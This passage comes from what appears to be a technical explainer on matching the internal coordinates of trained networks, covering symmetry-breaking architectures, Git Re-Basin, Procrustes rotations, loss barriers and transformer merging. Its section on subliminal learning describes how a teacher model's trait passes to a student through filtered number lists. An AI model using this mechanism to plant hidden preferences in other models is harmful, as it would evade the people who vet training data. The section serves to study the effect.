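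Adam can therefore make some axes special without giving any of them a fixed meaning across runs. If every feature lined up perfectly with the stored axes, one could match two streams of width $n$ by searching $n!\cdot2^n$ signed permutations instead of a continuous family of rotations. In real streams, features line up only partly with the axes, so searching only signed permutations could miss the best match.

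### Networks built without the symmetries

Another approach is to give the units permanent labels. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, did this in two ways. Their W-Asymmetric networks freeze some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, in a different pattern for each unit. Their σ-Asymmetric networks replace the usual activation function with

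$$\sigma(x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(Fx)\odot x$$

where $F$ is a fixed random matrix. Because $F$ mixes the coordinates, reordering the units no longer commutes with the activation function.

They trained pairs of networks independently, averaged the weights of each pair, and measured the loss barrier at the midpoint, which is how far the averaged network's test loss exceeded the pair's mean test loss.

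| Task | Standard | Standard, after matching units | σ-Asymmetric | W-Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 images | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet 8 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, paper classification | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Averaging the weights of two W-Asymmetric networks worked better without any matching than averaging those of two standard networks after an algorithm had reordered their units. Pairs of W-Asymmetric networks also tended to be as far apart in weight space as pairs of standard networks, so the low barriers don't mean that training found nearly the same weights twice.

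Both networks in a pair had the same frozen weights in the same places, so these weights act as shared labels, much as the sensor and motor symbols did in de Blanc's corridor. Two laboratories that froze different random weights would lose this advantage. The frozen weights also had to be much larger than ordinary trained ones to be effective, and the networks could take longer to train, especially when the modification was strong.

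Lim and colleagues also trained a simple network to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its raw list of weights. It explained 33% of the variance in accuracy for standard classifiers and 59% for W-Asymmetric ones. This fits the earlier suspicion that arbitrary unit order made information harder for Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier to use. But unit order cannot be the whole explanation here, because predictors unaffected by it also did better on the asymmetric networks.

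In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) broke the rotation symmetry inside attention heads. They added random biases to the queries and values, drew new biases for every training batch, and used the average biases after training. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens with four optimizers, including Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which is based on frictionless mechanics. In a frictionless system, a rotation symmetry implies a conserved angular momentum, and they argue that motion along the symmetry uses up energy that should go into reducing the loss.

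| Optimizer | Validation loss, standard attention | Validation loss, symmetry broken |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

Each figure is the better of two runs. Only AdamW, a common variant of Adam, got worse, and it is the only one of the four optimizers that does not at least approximately preserve the rotations. The large gain for ECD depended on the activation function in the feedforward layers. With the more common GELU, the gain shrank from about 0.49 to 0.03 on average, and the standard GELU models had a loss of 3.17, lower than any in the table.

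The change also gave one direction in each head a fixed role. The average query bias was 0.5 in every coordinate, so a token attracts more attention if its key points along $(1,1,\dots,1)$. In one head of the first layer, the best-aligned tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming", while word fragments such as "oll" pointed the opposite way. That direction can be compared across models without matching. The head's other axes remain ambiguous once training ends, because any rotation that leaves $(1,1,\dots,1)$ in place preserves the trained model's function.

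### Models with a common ancestor

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network need no such changes to the architecture. They begin with identical weights, so unit 17 in one starts out identical to unit 17 in the other. The natural first guess for the alignment map between them is therefore the identity map.

Singh's merging experiments show how much a common start can matter. When two rotated copies of a small language model were trained from scratch with Adam, averaging them gave a loss 0.052 nats higher than the mean of their separate losses, even after the best rotation of one onto the other. Averaging did not raise the loss for copies that had shared a short initial stretch of training, or for copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2-small weights. This shows that the weights of these copies remained compatible, but not that each unit kept its meaning.

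The common ancestor does not fix coordinates that fine-tuning introduces. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one freezes the pretrained weights and learns an update

$$\Delta W=BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, with $r$ (the rank) much smaller than the width of the model. For any orthogonal $Q$, the pair $BQ$ and $Q^\top A$ gives the same update. Column 3 of $B$ therefore need not correspond to column 3 in another adapter for the same model, and one should compare the products instead.

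### Subliminal learning

Cloud and co-authors (2025) found that a shared base model can also let a trait pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. After this training, the student names cats more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

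Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 family. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

A short calculation, a first-order version of a theorem in their paper, shows why the starting point matters. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let $L$ be a loss that is lower when a model has the trait. The teacher takes a small step $\varepsilon a$, where $a=-\nabla L(\theta_0)$. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, the teacher's outputs change by about $\varepsilon J(x)a$. The student then takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, averaged over some set of inputs:

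$$\Delta\theta\approx\eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]a$$

The resulting change in the trait loss is

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_x\|J(x)a\|^2\le0$$

To first order, the student cannot move away from the trait, whatever the inputs. It moves towards the trait unless the teacher's step had no first-order effect on the outputs for those inputs. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its own derivatives replace one copy of $J$ and its own trait direction replaces one copy of $a$. The result is no longer a square, so it can have either sign.

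The calculation covers one small step and a teacher whose weights have changed. In the experiments a prompt produced the teacher's preference, and the student took many steps, so the calculation makes the effect less mysterious without predicting its size. Nief and colleagues found that the size varies a great deal. They used 10,000 number lists per dataset and asked each student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. For wolves, Qwen's baseline was 8.9%, and the results depended on the rank of the LoRA update:

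| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Among other animals, the effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it did not appear at any rank for dolphins. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a LoRA update, the effect disappeared. They also found subliminal learning in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, so a shared base model is not enough to produce it.

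The prompt mattered as much as the rank. The students in the table saw Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. Removing that prompt for the test reduced the rank-32 result from 50.4% to 12.9%. A rank-8 student trained with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with the Qwen prompt.

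Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Their evidence supports this for the open models and settings they tested. It cannot show whether the same is true of the OpenAI models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The first-order calculation also does not require a low-rank update.

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from teacher to student only through outputs, so the transfer provides no map between their internal coordinates that could help locate the trait. Reordering the student's hidden units before training would not change its outputs. Gradient descent and Adam both preserve reorderings, so full fine-tuning would give the reordered student the same behavior as the original. The transfer would succeed whether or not anyone knew the reordering, so its success would not reveal it.

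Nief and colleagues used separate interventions on the student to learn where the LoRA update matters. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt kept most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere except that word left very little. The important part of the update was in the feedforward blocks of the first half of the network. These results show where the student's new weights act, but they don't locate a preference in the teacher, whose weights never changed.

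### Moving a task vector

Another, more direct way to move a trait is to copy the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. If fine-tuning turns $\theta_0$ into $\theta_1$, the difference $\tau=\theta_1-\theta_0$ is called a task vector. One can add it to another model fine-tuned from $\theta_0$, since both models started with the same coordinates.

For a relabeled copy with weights $g\theta_0$, the task vector needs relabeling too. If $g$ acts linearly on the weights,

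$$g\theta_0+g\tau=g(\theta_0+\tau)$$

so adding $g\tau$ gives exactly the function of the fine-tuned model. A task vector thus transforms like a steering direction, but in weight space.

The tanh network $2\tanh(x)-\tanh(3x)$ from earlier shows why this step is needed. Suppose fine-tuning raises the first outgoing weight from 2 to 3, so the task vector adds 1 to that weight. A copy with the two units swapped has outgoing weights $(-1,2)$. Adding 1 to the first gives $(0,2)$, which deletes the $\tanh(3x)$ term and leaves the $\tanh(x)$ term unchanged. The relabeled task vector adds 1 to the second weight instead, giving the correct weights $(-1,3)$.

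Separately pretrained models are not exact relabelings of each other. Rinaldi and co-authors (2025) nevertheless tried to carry task vectors from one pretrained transformer to another, first matching attention heads and then adjusting the weights within matched pairs. If the second model's weights are $g\theta_0+e$ for some mismatch $e$, adding $g\tau$ gives

$$g(\theta_0+\tau)+e$$

and the symmetry no longer guarantees what this network computes. The mismatch may be harmless, or it may interfere with the new skill, so one has to test the result.

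Even a successful transfer does not show which part of the task vector $\tau$ carries the trait. The vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including stylistic habits and unintended side effects. Adding all of it can reproduce a goal without identifying a readout or a steering direction for that goal.

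## Finding the transformation between two trained networks

So far the map $g$ that carries network A's activations to network B's was known. With trained networks, one has to estimate it. A natural way to start is to give both networks the same inputs and record the activations of one layer. Let the columns of $H_A$ and $H_B$ hold these activations, so that column $k$ of each matrix belongs to the same input. A good $g$ makes the squared error $\|H_B-gH_A\|^2$ small. Reorderings and rotations both preserve lengths, so for them

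$$\|H_B-gH_A\|^2=\|H_B\|^2+\|H_A\|^2-2\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}S_{ij},\qquad S=H_BH_A^\top$$

Only the last sum depends on $g$. The entry $S_{ij}$ is large when unit $i$ of B and unit $j$ of A tend to be strongly active on the same inputs. The task is to choose $g$ to maximize this sum, and the method depends on which matrices are allowed for $g$.

### Pairing units

If $g$ is a permutation matrix, the sum contains one entry from each row and each column of $S$. Choosing those entries for the largest total is the linear assignment problem, which also arises when a manager assigns workers to jobs. Take this similarity matrix:

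| | A's unit 1 | A's unit 2 | A's unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's unit 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B's unit 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| B's unit 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Pairing B's unit 1 with A's unit 2, B's unit 2 with A's unit 1, and the third units with each other gives $8+8+7=23$, the highest of the six possible totals. Pairing the two first units uses the largest entry, 9, but leaves at best 3 and 7 for the others, for a total of 19. Under the best pairing, if A's unit 2 measures progress towards a goal, the readout $(0,1,0)$ in A becomes $(1,0,0)$ in B.

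The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying all $n!$ of them, in time that grows roughly as $n^3$. Tanh units can also flip sign, so one solves the assignment problem with the absolute values of $S$, then gives each pair the sign of its entry in $S$. For ReLU units, correlations are a safer measure of similarity than raw products because the units' scale is arbitrary.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calls this procedure activation matching. It matches each layer separately, and all the activations come from one pass over the data.

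### Matching weights layer by layer

Ainsworth and colleagues also match units without any data, by comparing their weights. Suppose A and B are feedforward networks with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, and $P_\ell$ reorders the units of hidden layer $\ell$. Reordering turns A's matrix $W_\ell^A$ into $P_\ell W_\ell^AP_{\ell-1}^\top$, and the aim is to bring all of these matrices as close as possible to B's. (They reorder B to match A. The direction here is the one that carries a goal from A to B, and transposing a permutation matrix reverses it.)

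Each hidden layer's order affects two weight matrices, so the layers no longer separate. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, which means that no efficient algorithm for all cases is known or expected. However, if every permutation except $P_\ell$ stays fixed, what remains is an ordinary assignment problem with the similarity matrix

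$$S_\ell=W_\ell^BP_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^A)^\top+(W_{\ell+1}^B)^\top P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^A$$

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. The algorithm starts with every unit in its original place, visits the hidden layers in random order, solves this problem for each, and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, but the matching it finds may not be the best one overall.

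In a handful of tests on networks that differed only by a random reordering, the algorithm recovered the exact order after three or four passes. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for a ResNet50 image classifier. Averaging two ResNet50 models after matching them with repeated passes produced a model that classified 51% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 7% after a single pass.

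### Fitting a rotation

For the residual stream, $g$ can be any orthogonal matrix, and finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It has an exact solution. Write the singular value decomposition of the similarity matrix as $S=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i\ge0$. The sum to maximize is

$$\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}S_{ij}=\mathrm{tr}(g^\top U\Sigma V^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Z)=\sum_i\sigma_iZ_{ii},\qquad Z=V^\top g^\top U$$

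Since $Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore at most $\sum_i\sigma_i$. It reaches this value when $Z$ is the identity, which gives

$$g=UV^\top$$

If B is an exact copy of A rotated by $Q$, this formula recovers $Q$. Here $H_B=QH_A$, so $S=QH_AH_A^\top$. Writing $H_AH_A^\top=W\Lambda W^\top$ with $W$ orthogonal, we can take $U=QW$ and $V=W$, so $UV^\top=Q$. Recovering $Q$ requires A's activations to span the whole space. Otherwise some singular values are zero and several rotations fit equally well.

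The singular values of the $3\times3$ matrix above are about 15.6, 6.4 and 2.7, so the best orthogonal matrix scores their sum, 24.7, compared with 23 for the best reordering. The best orthogonal matrix always scores at least as high as the best reordering, because every permutation matrix is orthogonal. This holds even if B is a reordered copy of A with some noise added. A better fit is therefore no evidence that the true map mixes units, and one has to choose the class of maps from the architecture.

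### Putting the pieces together in a transformer

A transformer needs several of these maps at once. Theus and colleagues use one rotation, here called $Q$, for the whole residual stream and separate permutations within each layer.

For the rotation, they collect the weights that read from or write to the stream and solve the Procrustes problem with these in place of activations. Each feedforward unit then becomes part of an assignment problem like the one in Git Re-Basin, with $Q$ already applied. For attention heads, they compare the query-key product $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ and the value-output product $N=W_OW_V$. In the notation used here, the cost of pairing head $i$ of B with head $j$ of A is

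$$\|M_i^B-QM_j^AQ^\top\|^2+\|N_i^B-QN_j^AQ^\top\|^2$$

and solving an assignment problem gives the cheapest pairing.

The rotation and the permutations depend on each other. Two models with the same vocabulary have token embeddings that already correspond, but their feedforward weights correspond only after the units are paired. The procedure therefore alternates between finding the rotation and finding the permutations. For small vision transformers, it settled after about five rounds.

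So far nothing in the procedure has used the task. Theus and colleagues add a second stage, learned matching, which treats the maps themselves as trainable:

1. Apply the current maps to one model.
2. Average its weights with the other model's, giving each between 40% and 60% of the total.
3. Compute the averaged network's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Adjust the maps by gradient descent to lower that loss, and round each result to the nearest rotation or permutation.

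The original weights change only through the maps. Starting from the weight-matching solution matters a great deal. On a small image task, the loss barrier vanished within one or two passes over the data with that start, but was still positive after 15 passes without it.

The second stage mainly refined the rotation and left the permutations essentially unchanged. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, likewise found that training never changed a pairing. The pairings may have been right, or gradient descent may have trouble changing a discrete choice. Li and Shen describe these permutations as hard to optimize, which fits the second explanation.

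### Weights or activations

Weight matching needs no data and runs quickly, but it treats all weights as equally important, including those that hardly affect the output. Activation matching gives more importance to units that are strongly active on the chosen inputs. If a ReLU unit is off on all of them, its row or column of $S$ contains only zeros, so it is paired with whichever unit is left over. Weight matching can still match such a unit by its weights.

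For the networks in Git Re-Basin, activation matching and weight matching gave similar results, and weight matching was orders of magnitude faster. Weight matching did much better in the experiments of Theus and colleagues, but this may be because it allowed a larger class of maps, not because it used weights. Their weight matching could rotate the stream, while their activation matching, taken from Verma and Elbayad (2024), paired coordinates one to one.

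*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) summarizes newer methods that learn to produce the alignment instead of solving a new matching problem for each pair of networks.

### ResNets, width and the first zero barriers

Researchers mostly judge an alignment by its loss barrier, usually taken over the whole line between the two networks and not only at the midpoint. Let $\theta_A'$ be A's weights after alignment, and let $L$ be the loss on some dataset. The barrier is

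$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A'+\lambda\theta_B\big)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A')-\lambda L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

Some papers subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses instead, which makes little difference when those losses are close. Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected. A low-loss path is informative only if it is straight, because researchers have found curved low-loss paths between many pairs of independently trained networks without aligning them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths typically require either alignment or shared early training.

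Entezari and co-authors (2021) conjectured that most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent become linearly connected once their units are in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues gave the strongest early support. They found no barrier between networks with three layers of 512 units trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They also reported the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 images.

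That result held only for very wide versions of ResNet20, up to 32 times the normal width. At normal width, a barrier remained. Similarly, in the ResNets of Lim and colleagues from the previous section, matching removed a much larger share of the barrier when the networks were wider. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) also found large barriers after matching ResNet20 networks at one and two times the normal width.

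Narrow networks may have a good reordering of their neurons that the algorithm misses. There are too many orders to check, so a failed search cannot refute the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect instead that a more general linear map relates the activations of narrow networks, and that reordering is enough only at large width. If they are right, a permutation only approximates that map, even where the architecture allows no other exact symmetry.

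They list other failures too:

- Matching did not remove the barrier early in training.
- It failed for VGG image classifiers on MNIST.
- It failed for simpler MNIST networks when the learning rate was too low for stochastic gradient descent or too high for Adam.
- It failed for ConvNeXt, an architecture with few permutation symmetries.

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it.

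The ResNet20 models used LayerNorm instead of the usual BatchNorm. BatchNorm rescales each unit using statistics stored during training, and averaging two networks makes those statistics wrong, so they have to be recomputed. Jordan and co-authors (2022) extended the results to networks with BatchNorm and networks without normalization.

### Transformers up to seven billion parameters

The table gives loss barriers for pairs of transformers. The first three rows come from Theus and colleagues, who trained six-layer models from different random starts. The other rows come from Li and Shen, who downloaded pairs of public models. ViT stands for vision transformer, and Pythia and OLMo are families of language models.

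| Model | Stream width | Data | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ViT | 256 | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | – |
| Small ViT | 256 | CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 | – |
| Small GPT-2 | 512 | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | – |
| ViT-Small | 384 | ImageNet | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | ImageNet | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
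| ViT-Large | 1,024 | ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-14M | 128 | WikiText | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | WikiText | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | WikiText | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | WikiText | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,096 | WikiText | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

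Rotations made a clear difference in the small models. When Theus and colleagues allowed only permutations of the stream, learned matching left barriers of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 1.58 for GPT-2.

Weight matching hardly helped the public models and sometimes made the barrier larger. The reason is unclear, but these models are mostly bigger, and the models in a pair were usually trained on different data. For example, one model in each Pythia pair was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed.

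Li and Shen's dual learned matching applies trainable maps to both models. It also adds maps for the bases inside attention heads, which Theus and colleagues had left out. Removing the value-output maps raised the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.18 to 0.37, while removing the query-key maps had no effect. Li and Shen prove that transforming one model can always achieve the same result as transforming both, so the advantage of transforming both must come from easier optimization.

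Some of the remaining barriers are substantial in practice. Along the line between the two ViT-Large models, accuracy starts at 85.8%, falls to 69.4% and recovers to 83.0%. For OLMo-7B, perplexity rises from about 11 at the ends to 52 in the middle.

Mixture-of-experts models need one more kind of matching. In these models, a gate scores several small networks called experts and combines their outputs using a softmax of the scores. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) show that reordering the experts together with their scores preserves the model's function, as does adding the same linear function of the input to every score. They prove that, under mild conditions, a gate that uses all the experts has no other symmetries. After matching independently trained models, they found low-loss lines between them for several kinds of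 gate.

Many mixture-of-experts models run only the few highest-scoring experts. Tran and colleagues point out that an expert can then behave in any way on inputs that the gate sends to other experts. Two matched experts could therefore have the same readout on the inputs they receive but quite different readouts on the rest.

### How much a low barrier proves

A low barrier after weight matching is good evidence that the two networks divide computation among their units in similar ways, because the algorithm doesn't use the data and averaging unrelated units would normally ruin a network. Kiss and colleagues ran a more sensitive test on ResNet20 models at 16 times the normal width. Moving one matched network a tenth of the way towards the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without matching, the same step lowered it by 0.07 points, and steps in random directions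 had practically no effect.

The evidence is weaker after learned matching, which trains the maps to make averaged networks perform well. Li and Shen's results for Pythia-6.9B illustrate the problem:

| Share of the second model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity after matching | 13.22 | 9.72 | 15.71 | 9.80 | 12.98 |

A mixture with only 10% of the second model has a perplexity of 9.72, much better than either original. Without matching, the same mixture has a perplexity of 16.21, so mixing alone does not explain the gain. The maps have probably adapted the mixtures to WikiText, since Li and Shen trained the maps on text from that source. The maps cannot do this for the original models, because they leave those models' functions unchanged. The middle of the line has a barrier of 0.18 relative to the originals, but its loss is $\ln(15.71/9.72)=0.48$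 higher than that of the 10% mixture.

Even a real correspondence on one dataset may not extend to other tasks. The barrier for Pythia-1B was only 0.23, but the merged model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 64.4%, compared with 83.9% for an original model. On ARC-Easy, another science test, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. Li and Shen conclude that low barriers on WikiText do not yet imply that merging preserves other abilities.

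How a merged network compares with the originals also depends on the measure. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks, training loss rose from 0.0000 to 0.0141. The merged network had a test loss of 0.073, better than the separate networks' 0.111 to 0.153, but its test accuracy was slightly worse, at 98.3% compared with at least 98.5%.

None of these measures looks at a readout. On a given input, a translated readout $w'$ differs from the original score by

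$$w'\cdot h_B-w\cdot h_A=w'\cdot(h_B-gh_A)$$

(leaving out the constant $b$, which cancels). This error depends on how well $g$ fits in one particular direction, which may hardly affect the combined network's performance on its task, and the barrier depends on that performance. For example, let A have the hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, let B have $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$, and let both output only the first unit. Every network on the line between them outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, so the barrier is zero for any dataset and any loss, but the readout $(0,1)$ measures $x_2$ in A and $x_3$ in B.

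A high barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions, either. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks with two hidden layers of two ReLU units each. On inputs between $-1$ and $1$, both compute

$$f(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

but no reordering of their units removes the barrier. One network deals with $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Their first-layer activations are

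$$h_A=\big(1-x_1,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)\big),\qquad h_B=\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\ 1+x_2\big)$$

Suppose the goal is to make $x_2$ large. In B, a linear readout of the first layer gives $x_2$ exactly. In A, the first layer has the same activation for $x_2=0.2$ and $x_2=0.8$ when $x_1$ is fixed, so no map, linear or nonlinear, can carry the readout over to that layer. This is true even though the two networks agree on every allowed input.

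## When several transformations fit equally well

The methods of the previous section always return one alignment map, even when many others fit the evidence equally well. Choosing among exact symmetry maps is harmless because they all give a translated goal the same score on every input. The maps in this section fit only the available evidence, so they can disagree on ordinary inputs, in which case choosing a different map changes the goal.

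### Fewer examples than dimensions

The best rotation in the previous section was $g=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the similarity matrix $S$ (up to a constant factor, the cross-covariance matrix if the activations have mean zero). Only the nonzero singular values affect how well $g$ fits. If $S$ has rank $r$ and the stream has width $d$, every matrix

$$g=U\begin{pmatrix}I_r&0\\0&R\end{pmatrix}V^\top$$

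fits equally well, where $R$ is any orthogonal matrix of size $d-r$. Software returns one of these, but its choice of $R$ is arbitrary.

For example, two networks might have three-coordinate streams and the same activations, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, on two shared inputs. A rotation or reflection fitted to these inputs must keep the first two axes in place, but it can either keep or reverse the third. The readout $(0.6,0,0.8)$ therefore has two possible translations, $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and $(0.6,0,-0.8)$, which agree on both fitted inputs. On a third input with activation $(0,0,1)$ in both networks, the first translation gives $0.8$ and the second gives $-0.8$. Including that input in the fit would have ruled out reversing the third axis.

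With 300 paired examples and a width of 4,096, $S$ has rank at most 300, or 299 if one subtracts the means first. At rank 300, the matrix $R$ has $3{,}796\times3{,}795/2=7{,}202{,}910$ degrees of freedom, 86% as many as a rotation has without any data. A randomly chosen goal direction has on average $300/4{,}096$, or about 7%, of its squared length in the subspace that the examples fix, and transformations that fit equally well can send the rest almost anywhere.

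Real goal directions are not random, and some lie entirely in the span of the fitted examples. A difference of means computed from those examples does, so the map handles it correctly when B is a rotated copy. But the map is unnecessary there, because the same difference can be computed directly from B's activations. A map is more useful for directions that come from elsewhere, which the examples may not cover. Examples that capture most of the variation in the activations are not enough either. When Ashkboos and colleagues compressed models, directions that hardly varied on one kind of text mattered on another.

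Small singular values cause a milder version of the problem. Reversing axis $i$ of the fit lowers the total similarity by $2\sigma_i$. Rotating axes $i$ and $j$ by an angle $\theta$ lowers it by $(\sigma_i+\sigma_j)(1-\cos\theta)$, so noise determines the angle when both values are tiny.

Murphy and Brostow use a map that keeps the $r$ matched directions and sends everything else to zero. This map is also the average of all the best-fitting maps, because each $R$ cancels with $-R$. It therefore sends a goal direction outside the matched part to zero rather than to an arbitrary direction. For transfers between language models and image classifiers, they fitted maps on at most 588 class names, so those maps have rank at most 587.

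More data is often easy to get. A language model produces an activation for every token, so a few pages of text can supply more than 4,096 of them. If B is a rotated copy of A, the same rotation applies at every layer, so one fit can use activations from all layers. Data is scarcer when each example is a separate word, concept or staged scene.

### Two clouds without labels

Sometimes we do not know which of B's activations correspond to which of A's, for example because the two networks saw different texts, or because one processes images and the other captions. We then cannot compute $S$ and can only compare the overall shapes of the two clouds of activations.

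Suppose B is a rotated copy of A, and the two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. With enough data, the covariance matrices satisfy $\Sigma_B=g\Sigma_Ag^\top$, so $g$ must map each eigenvector of $\Sigma_A$ to an eigenvector of $\Sigma_B$ with the same eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues differ, each eigenvector can still be mapped with either sign, so $2^d$ maps match the covariances perfectly. At width 4,096, that number has 1,234 digits. If an eigenvalue repeats $k$ times, any rotation within its $k$-dimensional eigenspace fits equally well.

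A wrong sign is about the worst possible error when transferring a goal. If a steering direction lies along an eigenvector, its two translations are $v$ and $-v$, and using the wrong one may make a network avoid a target it should approach.

Other features of the clouds can determine some of the signs. If the mean along an axis is not zero, or one tail is longer than the other, only one sign makes the clouds agree. A normal distribution with mean zero has no such features, so all $2^d$ maps remain no matter how much data we collect. In general, if a transformation $s$ leaves A's cloud unchanged, then $g$ and $gs$ fit equally well. The stabilizer played a similar role earlier, but here $s$ only has to preserve the cloud as a whole. It may exchange the activations of different inputs, so the candidate maps can give the same input different scores.

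### Addition modulo 5

Networks A and B both add numbers modulo 5, so that $2+4=1$. Both use the symbols 0 to 4, but someone may have renamed the symbols for B. Which renamings would preserve the task?

Multiplying every number by $k$ does, because $ka+kb=k(a+b)$. For $k=1,2,3,4$ this gives

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Times 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
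| Times 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Times 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under "times 3", for example, $2+4=1$ becomes $1+2=3$, which is also correct. There are no other such renamings, because once we know the new name of 1, addition determines the names of $1+1$, $1+1+1$ and so on.

The goal "make the answer 0" has a single translation, since every renaming leaves 0 alone. "Make the answer 1" has four, because the target can become 1, 2, 3 or 4. "Make the answer 1 or 4" has two, because the pair $\{1,4\}$ becomes either itself or $\{2,3\}$. A goal that describes a relation, such as "make the two inputs equal", has only one. The same missing labels can therefore make some goals ambiguous but not others. One known pair would remove the ambiguity. If A's 1 is B's 3, the renaming must be "times 3". Addition modulo 47, the task in Singh's transformer experiment, has 46 renamings, and one known pair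 other than zero is again enough.

A trained network may break this symmetry through its internal geometry. Suppose it stores each number $a$ as the point at angle $2\pi fa/5$ on a circle, with a learned frequency $f$ of 1 or 2. At frequency 1 the neighbors of 0 are 1 and 4, and at frequency 2 they are 2 and 3. If both networks learned frequency 1, a renaming that also preserves distances must be "times 1" or "times 4". Distances cannot rule out "times 4" because it reflects the circle, which reverses direction but leaves every distance unchanged.

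But the extra geometry can also produce a wrong match. If nobody renamed anything and the networks learned different frequencies from different random starts, matching the circles while respecting addition pairs A's 1 with B's 2 or 3. Both pairings are wrong, although they fit the geometry and the arithmetic perfectly.

### Aligning text encoders without pairs

Practical work on unpaired alignment began with translation between languages. Conneau and co-authors (2018) used adversarial training to learn a map between two languages' word vectors without a dictionary. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones, and trained the map to make them harder to distinguish.

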